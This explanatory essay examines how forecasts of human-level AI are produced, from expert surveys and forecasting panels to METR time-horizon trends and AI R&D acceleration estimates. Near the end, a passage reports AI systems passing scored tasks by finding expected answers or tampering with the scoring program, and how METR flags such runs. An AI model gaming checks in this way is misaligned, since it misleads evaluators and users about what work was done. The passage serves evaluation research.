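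Analysts can also average the years instead of the probabilities, but the ordinary mean is useless for this because a few extreme answers can dominate it. The mean answer to "when is FAOL 50% likely?" was 784,000 years. About eight "never" answers per thousand, each recorded as 100 million years, would be enough to produce that figure. The median isn't distorted by a few extreme answers, and it gives the same curve whether it is taken over years or over probabilities. For example, if at least half of the respondents put 50% or more on HLMI by 2060, then at least half of them have a 50% date of 2060 or earlier.

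Using the median of the survey responses instead of the mean lowers the probabilities for early years and raises them for late ones. For early years, most respondents give low probabilities, but a minority gives high ones, which pulls up the mean but not the median. For late years, most respondents are nearly certain, and a doubtful minority pulls the mean down. The effect is largest for FAOL. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large group of respondents near 0% and another near 100%. Few of them hold a view close to the mean, which falls between the two groups, although the median isn't much better in this case.

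### Pooling the two questions

Adamczewski argues that HLMI and FAOL are two framings of one question and that a single headline estimate should include both. He pooled the answers, resampling the FAOL answers to give the two questions equal weight, and used flexible curves and medians. The table compares his results with those of the original method.

| Questions and method | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
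|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Grace and colleagues published 2116 for FAOL, so his rerun of their method differs slightly from theirs.)

Pooling accounts for nearly all of the move from 2047 to 2073. When Adamczewski applied his own settings to each question separately, the 50% dates were very similar to the published ones. Using medians has more effect on the 20% and 80% dates. It brings the 80% date forward to 2103, earlier than for either question under the original method. The period between the 20% and 80% dates also shrinks, from 79 years for HLMI to 55 years for the pooled answers, even though the pool includes two groups that disagree strongly. This narrowing comes mostly from using medians, not from greater certainty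 among researchers.

Adamczewski rates his own changes, and the ratings vary a lot.

| Change | Effect | His confidence that it is an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Show the spread of individual views | High, on how people understand the result | Very high |
| Pool HLMI and FAOL | High, on how people understand the result | Moderate |
| Use the median instead of the mean | High, on the numbers | Very low |
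| Use flexible curves | Minimal, on the numbers | High |

The change in averaging has a large effect on the numbers, and he is least sure about it. He chose the median mainly because it gives the same result whether it is taken over years or over probabilities, and he considers the original mean a reasonable option. He is fairly sure about the change in curves, which has almost no effect on the numbers.

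The change Adamczewski is most confident about, showing the spread of individual answers, doesn't alter the date. The published charts showed a 95% confidence interval around the average curve, which indicates how precisely the survey measured the average. It is narrow because the sample was large, and it is easy to misread as the range of expert opinion. A band containing 95% of individual curves would cover almost the entire chart. Adamczewski instead shows the middle half of respondents, whose estimates of the chance of human-level AI by 2048 still ranged from 1% to 60%.

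There is a good case for keeping the original method. The mean preserves the views of a minority that expects HLMI soon, which matters to anyone preparing for early arrival, and it limits the influence of people who are overconfident that nothing will happen. Using the same method in every round also means that a change in the date reflects a change in the answers. If respondents think of tasks and occupations as different things, pooling gives a date for an event that none of them had in mind. The pooled date also depends on the choice to weight the two questions equally. More than twice as many people answered the HLMI question, so counting every respondent once would give an earlier date.

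Adamczewski replies that AI Impacts already combines the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also disagree, so anyone who objects to pooling on principle would have to separate those too. He also doubts that publishing two dates leads people to read both. Of 20 articles he checked that cite the 2023 survey, seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only HLMI, and one gave both. The sample is small, but news coverage can also favor HLMI. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* has the HLMI result in its headline and mentions FAOL only in the text.

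Adamczewski is probably right that readers remember the earlier date, but that doesn't make 2073 a better estimate for human-level AI. If the occupation questions make people think harder about difficult cases, it may be right to give the FAOL answers more than half the weight. If many respondents misread FAOL as requiring adoption, those answers should get less than half. Without an experiment that explains the gap, a 50–50 split is just a compromise. The 2024 round still has separate dates for the two questions.

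### What to ask about a quoted date

The 2023 survey alone can support 50% dates of 2040, 2047, 2057, 2073 and 2116. Someone who reads that "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" should therefore ask a few things before relying on it:

- Did respondents date tasks or occupations? This makes the largest difference, about seventy years in 2023.
- Did they supply years, probabilities or, as in the AI Impacts surveys, some of each? A survey that only asks for years will probably produce earlier dates.
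- Is the average a mean or a median? This matters most for the 20% and 80% dates, so a reader who is worried about early arrival should check it first.
- Does the range around the date describe the disagreement among respondents, or only the precision of their average?
- If the date is supposed to have moved, are the question and the method the same as before? A journalist who compared the original 2047 with Adamczewski's 2073 could report a slip of 26 years, although both dates come from answers that researchers gave in the same few weeks of October 2023.

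## Repeated expert panels and forecasting platforms

When results differ between one-off surveys, it is hard to tell whether people changed their minds or different people responded. These surveys also give respondents no reason to be accurate. Standing panels and forecasting websites are meant to fix both problems by questioning the same people repeatedly and scoring their answers against what happens.

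### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to survey it about once a month for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and the first three survey waves. The panel had reached its ninth wave by the time of the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

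LEAP began with 339 experts, about 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. The experts are computer scientists who work on AI, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers. The institute looked for people a policymaker might consult, such as highly cited authors and contributors to leading models. It also accepted recommendations from people it had invited.

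The panel includes some of the company staff whom AI Impacts has trouble reaching. By the institute's count, 20 of the original experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the forecasts of the four groups of experts, and few were statistically significant. If people in the industry shared their chief executives' expectations, they should have predicted noticeably faster progress than everyone else. Twenty people are too few to say much about the leading companies, though.

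Self-selection is still a problem. The institute's lists for the four groups had 4,013 names, and 280 of those people (7%) completed at least one survey. The response rate could be higher than 7%, because the institute may not have written to everyone on the lists. To correct for uneven participation, the institute weights the answers so that the panel resembles its original lists in observable characteristics. The weighting didn't change the main results, but it can't correct for traits that nobody recorded, such as enthusiasm for AI.

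Panelists put in more effort than most survey respondents. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and the median superforecaster spent 90, while the Pew Research Center aims for 10 to 15 minutes in its surveys of the American public. Panelists also explain their answers in writing, so researchers can see the reasons for a disagreement as well as its size.

### Paying for accuracy

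AI Impacts pays respondents the same amount whatever they answer, so those who want to raise or calm alarm can exaggerate without losing money. LEAP ties part of the reward to accuracy through a proper scoring rule, which gives people their best expected score when they report what they believe.

The Brier score is a common example. A forecaster who gives an event probability p gets a penalty of (1 − p)² if it happens and p² if it doesn't. Someone who privately believes the probability is q therefore has an expected penalty of:

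q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

The expected penalty is smallest when p equals q. If someone believes the probability is 30%, answering 30% gives an expected penalty of 0.21, while answering 10% or 50% gives 0.25.

The institute can only apply such a rule if the question has clear resolution criteria and the outcome is known while someone is still scoring the forecasts. LEAP therefore mixes long-range questions with others that resolve within months, such as what METR's time horizon (the length of task an AI system can complete) will be at the end of the year.

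### The same people, nine months later

Wave 8 ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and repeated a question from the first wave about AI's impact by 2040. Respondents answered on a scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

These changes can't be due to new respondents. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that 15% of participants went up by more than one level, while 11% went down by more than one. Two separate samples would have shown only the small net rise.

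However, this comparison leaves out roughly a third of the panel's original experts and superforecasters, who may have changed their views differently. Panelists can also see how others answered earlier waves and may drift towards the majority. That would make averaging less useful, since it works best when people guess independently.

### The dispute over the 23%

Some outcomes are hard to score because people may disagree about what happened. In the first wave, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer.

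The institute let the panel judge which scenario came true. It asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for actual progress. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow.

Murphy and colleagues first reported this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely mirror the rapid scenario. The blogger titotal objected in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that a forecast of a vote share isn't a probability. Someone who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

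In titotal's example, one expert on a 57-member panel thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. The expert expects 49 members to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 11 to choose it if it isn't. (The post gives 13 at one point, but its results require 11.) The expected number of votes for "rapid" is 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 11, or about 20, which is 35% of the panel. Because the institute scores answers by squared error, the expert's best answer is 35%, even though the expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely.

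We can also run the same calculation backwards. Under these assumptions, an expert whose best answer is 23% believes rapid progress has only about a 6% chance. The two numbers would match if the panel were always unanimous and right.

Few panelists are likely to have done this algebra during the survey. The question took up three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and titotal thinks many people simply gave their own probability of rapid progress. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. If everyone had misread it in that way, the original report would have been right by accident. Nobody knows how many did, so it isn't clear what the 23% measures.

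The institute corrected the wording to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question's design, saying it can score a forecast of the panel's vote. Ezra Karger, a co-author of the report, added that the question separates a stubborn panelist's own view from what that panelist expects other experts to conclude. He also argued that the error had little effect on the report's five main findings because several pieces of evidence support each one.

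titotal accepts that the other findings stand, but suggests asking panelists directly for their own probability as well as asking a question that can be scored. This seems right. The institute needs something it can score, while most readers want to know what the experts believe.

Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, raised a separate objection in a comment on titotal's post. Even the slow scenario includes robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes. Panelists who expect less than that still have to choose one of the three scenarios, and the label "slow" may lead them to think it is the least they should expect. The institute could test this by showing part of the panel a scenario with almost no progress.

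### What LEAP's 2050 means

The AGI question in Wave 8 also depends on the panel's verdict, but panelists estimated the probability of a majority vote rather than the vote share.

The median expert gave an 80% chance of a majority before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median expert's median year was 2050, with quartiles at 2039 and 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. Multiplying the experts' conditional probabilities by 80% gives a rough overall probability of a majority by each year.

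| By | Chance, if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. If the chance rises in a straight line between the 2050 and 2065 figures, that happens around 2057 or 2058. A headline that experts expect AGI by 2050 therefore puts their forecast about seven years too early.

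It also leaves out that the forecast is for when most panelists will say AGI exists. They might take years to accept that a system meets the definition in every non-physical occupation, so AGI could exist well before the date they gave. They might also declare it too early after an impressive launch. The remaining 20% covers AGI arriving after 2100 or never, and AGI that exists without convincing most of the panel.

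The Forecasting Research Institute's definition isn't entirely consistent either. The main text compares AI with the 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote to the same results compares it with "the top human performance". Panelists presumably saw the main-text version, but anyone using the footnote's stricter standard would probably give a later date.

Forecasters are unlikely to be paid for getting the year right, because the institute has committed to three years of surveys and there may be no panel left in 2050 to judge the answer. On this question, LEAP still benefits from asking repeatedly, but it loses most of the benefit of scoring the forecasts.

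### Questions with written tests

Metaculus lists tests in advance, so it doesn't need a panel's verdict. Forecasters can change their answers at any time, and the site combines them into one forecast, whose median is called the "community median".

The question about the first "general AI" system has four criteria, all harder than those for "weakly general AI". Three are a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, a high score on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects, and a high score on APPS, a set of programming problems. The fourth, listed in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, is a robotics test in which the system has to assemble a model car. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market that copies the question, says that "at least some humans" must be able to complete each test, so a typical college-educated person might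 fail.

The question can't resolve until a single system passes all four tests. If AI had already passed three and had an even chance of assembling the car by 2031, the median would be 2031 however well AI could write or program.

The last test that AI passes may not be the one that requires the most intelligence. A company has little commercial reason to check whether its best chatbot can get through Montezuma's Revenge, which the definition of weakly general AI requires. In an adversarial Turing test, a judge might also expose a chatbot by asking for something its developer has trained it to refuse, in which case the date would depend partly on company policy.

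Even a system that met every criterion might not act independently enough to replace human workers, as a summary on Longterm Wiki warns.

When a vote settles whether a system counts as weakly general AI, the official date is the day somebody first publicly described the system and its abilities, even if the vote comes much later. A forecast date can therefore pass while the question is still open and later prove correct. This could still happen with January 2026, the median forecast that The Decoder once reported.

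This rule also matters for the latest forecasts shown on Metaculus in October 2026. About 1,800 people had forecast weakly general AI, and about 1,900 had forecast the stricter version.

| Question | 25% date | Median | 75% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | 23 September 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 1 November 2029 |
| General AI | 26 March 2028 | 8 November 2030 | October 2036 |

The community was still giving a 25% chance that weakly general AI had arrived by 23 September, which had already passed. Some forecasters may think that an existing system qualifies and that a ruling will eventually confirm it. Others have probably just not updated their forecasts. If outdated forecasts explain all of the 25%, the median should be where the curve reaches 62.5%, by the same calculation as for the cooking robot. That is roughly autumn 2028, about a year later than the date on the site.

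### Who is forecasting

Even when forecasts are repeated and scored, someone still has to choose whom to ask. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees when there would be a 50% chance of AGI. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 2033. The middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036, and none was later than 2045.

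The organizers defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. Their definition is otherwise worded much like that of full automation of labor (FAOL), which covers every occupation.

| Group | Event | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | HLMI | 2042 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | FAOL | 2098 |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | More than 90% of roles automatable | 2033 |
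| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree AGI exists | 2050, if this happens before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree AGI exists | 2047, if this happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus forecasters, October 2026 | One system passes four tests | November 2030 |

The safety leaders' date is 17 years earlier than the LEAP experts', even though their definition includes manual work and LEAP's doesn't. Several attendees said including manual work had made their dates later. LEAP's definition is stricter in other ways, since the system has to outperform very good professionals and most of the panel has to agree that it does. These stricter requirements could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

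The choice of group probably explains much of the rest. People who think AGI is many decades away have less reason to build a career in AI safety, so few of them would attend such a meeting. One critic of the survey also complained that the organizers had invited people partly because they shared a particular set of ideas. The attendees' agreement is therefore weak evidence, because the meeting would tend to attract people who agree whether or not they are right. They may still be right, and they have probably thought about the subject more than most AI researchers.

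Track records could help readers decide which group to trust. LEAP and Metaculus score their forecasters, but the safety leaders' survey and the AI Impacts surveys don't. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on geopolitical questions, though, and someone who is good at predicting next year's benchmark scores may have no special insight into the 2040s. Murphy and colleagues plan to examine whether forecasters who are accurate on short-term questions tend to hold particular long-term views. Their results could show whether the best forecasters expect AGI earlier or later than the rest, but not whether their dates are right.

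## Turning benchmark trends into an arrival date

The forecasts described so far all come from asking people for a date. A forecaster can also calculate one from test results by choosing a measure of what AI systems can do, fitting a trend to it, deciding which level counts as human, and extending the trend to that level. The arithmetic is easy to check, so most of the disagreement is about the choices that go into it.

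### Measuring tasks in human hours

Most benchmarks saturate too soon to support a long trend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, addresses this by ranking tasks according to how long they take people, which puts easy and hard tasks on one scale. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) helped introduce the measure, called the time horizon. A system's 50% time horizon is how long humans typically take to do tasks that the system completes with 50% probability.

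*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures time horizons. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity problems that a program can score. Skilled contractors attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI system then tries each task six times.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take about two hours for a person new to the project, such as a freelancer. Someone who already knows the code would be quicker, and the AI usually finishes much faster than a person would. The AI's success rate on tasks of that length averages about 50%, but it varies widely from task to task. When METR tested GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and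 had mixed results on the rest.

To find the horizon, METR fits a logistic curve to each system's results. The curve runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · log₂(H₅₀ / t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, p(t) is the AI's chance of succeeding, H₅₀ is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H₅₀, the logarithm is zero and the chance is 50%.

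The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. A chance of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so β · log₂(H₅₀ / H₈₀) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Rearranging gives:

H₈₀ = H₅₀ · 2^(−1.39/β)

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The first is 10.7 times the second, or 3.4 doublings, so β is about 0.41, which means each doubling of task length cut the model's odds of success by about a third. The same curve would put the model's 99% horizon at roughly seven seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

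### Extending the line

Horizons that double at a steady rate form a straight line on a logarithmic chart. METR found that this pattern fitted systems released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than linear growth or a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date. METR also rejects a curve that levels off, because the data show no slowdown from which to estimate where growth would stop.

The estimated doubling time depends on the starting year. Ziegler and colleagues found a doubling about every seven months since 2019, and thought the trend might have accelerated in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The series from 2019 has the most data, but its first systems could barely write a paragraph. The series from 2024 reflects current methods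 but includes few systems. By November 2026 the usual figure was about four months, as in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

To get a date, suppose the horizon is H₀ at time t₀ and doubles every d. At a later time t, it will be H₀ · 2^((t − t₀)/d). Setting this equal to the target horizon H* and solving for t gives:

t = t₀ + d · log₂(H*/H₀)

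METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more in March 2026. If the starting point is 16 hours and the target is a working month of 167 hours, the horizon has to become 10.4 times as long, which takes about 3.4 doublings.

| Doubling time | Time needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (the trend since 2024) | About 300 days | January 2027 |
| 4 months | 13.5 months | Around the end of April 2027 |
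| 207 days (close to the original seven months) | 700 days | February 2028 |

Choosing a different trend moves the date by about thirteen months, and changing the target can move it further. The next table shows the effect of the target for a doubling time of four months.

| Target | Doublings | Date |
|---|---|---|
| A working week (40 hours), 50% success | 1.3 | August 2026 |
| A working month (167 hours), 50% success | 3.4 | Around the end of April 2027 |
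| A working month, 80% success | 5.4 | Around the end of 2027 |
| A working year (2,000 hours), 50% success | 7.0 | July 2028 |

(The 80% row starts from four hours, the 80% horizon that the writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives for the same model.)

Changing the target from a working week to a working year delays the date by almost two years, and METR's data doesn't show which target is right. People who think a month-long project requires nearly every skill that a career does will choose 167 hours, while those who think workers spend years learning what they need for their most valuable work will choose a much longer target. More test results won't settle this disagreement, because it is more about human work than about AI.

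These targets also fall short of human-level AI as the expert surveys define it. An AI with a 167-hour horizon would complete about half of METR-style tasks that take a person a month of work. METR says that even an eight-hour horizon wouldn't let AI automate all jobs, because most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. It has found similar growth in other fields, but from different starting levels, and expects horizons for economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon in some occupation is a hundredth of its horizon in software, that occupation is 6.6 doublings behind, or more than two years at four months per doubling. HLMI also includes physical work, which METR's main trend doesn't measure.

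Even the starting level is uncertain. On the new set of tasks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. The interval spans 2.1 doublings, or more than eight months of progress at the four-month rate, and a forecast that gives one date without a range omits this uncertainty.

### A scale made from many benchmarks

Most benchmarks report a percentage, which is harder to extrapolate than a time horizon. In log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), a rise from 2% to 4% is a step of 0.71, nearly as large as the 0.81 step from 10% to 20%, even though it covers only a fifth as many percentage points. A rise from 50% to 60% is a step of only 0.41.

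If AI improves on a benchmark by 0.75 in log-odds every three months, starting from a score of 2%, its scores will be 2%, 4%, 8%, 16%, 29%, 46%, 65%, 80%, 89% and 95%. The log-odds rise at a constant rate, but the scores seem to show almost no progress at first, then a breakthrough, and finally a plateau. A forecaster who saw only the first two scores and extended them in a straight line would expect AI to take six years to reach 50%, when it would actually take less than a year and a half.

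Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, uses this idea to combine many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index treats each score as the result of a system's ability and a benchmark's difficulty:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the system's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker systems from stronger ones. A system whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Epoch estimates all three together. Because many systems have been run on overlapping sets of benchmarks, Epoch can place a model that has saturated an old benchmark on the same scale as a model that scores zero on a new one.

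Epoch has estimated that the best systems gain about 14 to 15 ECI points a year. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rate of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The units are arbitrary, so a forecaster has to translate them into things that AI can do. Naam's rule of thumb is that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, based on the systems that METR tested. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, and at 16.4 points, every 3.7 months. Both are close to METR's recent trend, but this is only partly independent support because the ECI and METR's horizon both rely on tasks with clear answers.

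The index has no score that stands for a human professional. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, not even the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A forecaster could extend the index to any date, but would still have to guess the score at which a model would pass Hong's test.

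Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no good y-axis. Nobody can show that each extra ECI point, or each doubling of the horizon, always adds the same amount of ability, the way each extra degree Celsius always adds the same amount of heat. Lewis therefore thinks that claims that AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" have no clear meaning.

Lewis seems right about such claims, but a date forecast can work without equal units. It needs a measure that has followed a regular path so far and a level on that measure that corresponds to the event. His argument still removes one reason to trust the extrapolation. If the units have no fixed meaning, a straight line on the chart might just reflect how someone built the scale, and the line could bend when the test changes.

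Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found something like this in METR's data. METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian dropped this assumption and re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. In the new estimates, difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and rises steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

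The best systems passed through this easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, which may explain part of the rapid growth since then. If so, the 89-day doubling time is a little too fast for longer tasks. The four-month figure may be safer, although nobody has enough data to say whether difficulty keeps rising at the same rate for tasks longer than a working day.

### From longer tasks to an automated coder

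The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, uses time horizons to forecast an "automated coder", an AI that could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. Its members call METR's benchmark "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports. They combine it with evidence on coding uplift (how much AI speeds up programmers) and AI companies' revenue.

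The core of the method is the date formula with two changes. The forecasters give a range of horizons that might be enough for an automated coder, since nobody knows the right one. They also allow the doubling time to change over the forecast period.

One reason it might change is that later doublings may be easier. A person who can manage a one-month project probably needs few new skills for a two-month project, while the step from one minute to two might involve learning quite different things. If each doubling takes a fraction r of the time that the previous one took, then n doublings take:

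d · (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then goes from 16 hours to a working month in about 12 months instead of 13.5, and to a working year in about 21 instead of 28. Infinitely many doublings take only 40 months in total, so every target, however demanding, has an arrival date within that time. A small assumption about r can therefore affect the date more than the choice of target does. METR's comparison found no sign of such a curve, but it covered systems only up to March 2025.

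The doubling time could also shorten if AI speeds up coding and, with it, AI research. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes one way to measure the effect on coding. In a pilot, researchers randomly assigned participants to work with either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot used only one task, and it didn't measure how much either model helps compared with working alone.

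Faster coding also speeds up research by a smaller factor. If coding is a share s of the work and AI makes coding u times faster, the whole project becomes 1 / ((1 − s) + s/u) times faster. Suppose coding is half the work. Making it 1.8 times faster then makes the project about 1.3 times faster, and even instant coding would only double the project's speed. To more than double it, AI also has to help with the rest of the work, such as deciding which experiments to run.

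Revenue is a cruder guide than benchmarks to when human-level AI will arrive. An AI system that can replace programmers should earn its developer roughly what those programmers were paid, so a forecaster can extrapolate revenue growth to estimate when it will reach that amount. Revenue is a useful check on benchmark scores because customers don't pay for the scores themselves. But competition can push prices far below the value of the work, and a company can increase its revenue by selling the same abilities to more people.

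The best evidence that feedback has begun comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October and saw internal data, including results for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

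If this doubling of speed applied in full to time horizons, their doubling time would fall from four months to two, and the trend would have reached a working month by October 2026. Nobody has reported a measured horizon close to a working month. The calculation probably counts some of the acceleration twice, because the four-month figure already includes models from 2026.

METR also warns, according to Infobae, that the index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that adding unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier rate. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't easily settle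 this because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that its researchers found most informative.

Whether the acceleration continues matters even more than its current size. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A single jump to twice the old speed would have a much smaller effect, and one year of data can't clearly distinguish such a jump from compounding acceleration. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that after METR's assessment, Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, went back to expecting an intelligence explosion in 2027.

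An automated coder still wouldn't be human-level AI. The AI Futures Project has separate milestones for AI that can automate all of AI research and AI that can do every digital task (thezvi discusses both in *Quickly, There's No Time*). The second is roughly what the Forecasting Research Institute's panel means by AGI, except that the panel allows AI to fail at some tasks. Dates for an automated coder therefore can't be compared directly with the panel's dates.

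### Horizons beyond 16 hours

METR warns that the tasks behind its 2026 estimates can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. To measure a 50% horizon well, METR needs tasks that the system usually completes and longer ones that it usually fails. It had only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and it had timed people on just five of those, so the times for the other 26 are estimates. When a system completes most of the longest tasks, the fitted curve crosses 50% beyond their length, and a few more successes can change the estimated horizon a lot.

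This affects the worked example, which starts from 16 hours. If Mythos Preview's true horizon was 32 hours, the dates for the working month and working year should both be one doubling time earlier.

A forecaster can avoid the unreliable measurement by starting from an earlier system. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 with a horizon of 320 minutes on the newer set of tasks. That is about five doublings short of a working month, which at four months each gives July 2027, compared with the end of April in the original calculation. The difference is about three months, less than the effect of choosing a different trend or target. But starting from an earlier system can't show whether the trend has sped up or slowed down since early 2026.

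Some forecasters use capability indexes to estimate time horizons on longer tasks. Naam describes an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's internal index to infer that the strongest available models can handle tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Such estimates assume that the relationship between the index and the horizon on shorter tasks still holds on longer ones, which METR can't yet measure well.

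Longer tasks would be a better solution, and METR has begun adding them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents new evaluations of public models. Newsroom America reports that METR added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. The update's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Timing a skilled person on a month-long task is expensive even once, so estimated human times will probably remain common for the longest tasks.

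### Cheating and faulty tasks

An AI system can pass an automatically scored task without doing the work, for example by finding the expected answer or tampering with the scoring program. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, was about 11 hours when it counted such runs as failures and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Scoring the same runs differently changed the estimate by 4.6 doublings, or more than 18 months at the four-month rate.

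METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag possible cheating, and several people review the flagged runs before it settles the scores. For a forecast of useful work, 11 hours is the more sensible figure, because an employer gains nothing from a program that only appears to work. It may still be too low, because it counts every run with cheating as a failure, even though the model might have been able to complete the task honestly. More frequent cheating therefore makes a system's horizon less certain, even when METR catches every case.

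Runs without cheating can also get the wrong score, because some tasks contain mistakes. Audits of SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming problems, have found faulty tasks. When METR prepared Time Horizon 1.1, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others. The removals and changes were generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or cheating was too easy. The new version lowered one GPT-4 estimate by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which shortened the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. This moves the projected date for tasks that take a working month more than two months earlier, without any change in what AI can do.

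METR replies that most of its new estimates lie within the old confidence intervals, and that the doubling time over the whole period since 2019 hardly changed. It thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

Errors in the human times affect the height of the trend line more than its slope. If every task takes people twice as long as METR believes, every horizon doubles and the line moves up without getting steeper. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by including the uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or 1.2 doublings, which would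 shift the forecast date by about five months.

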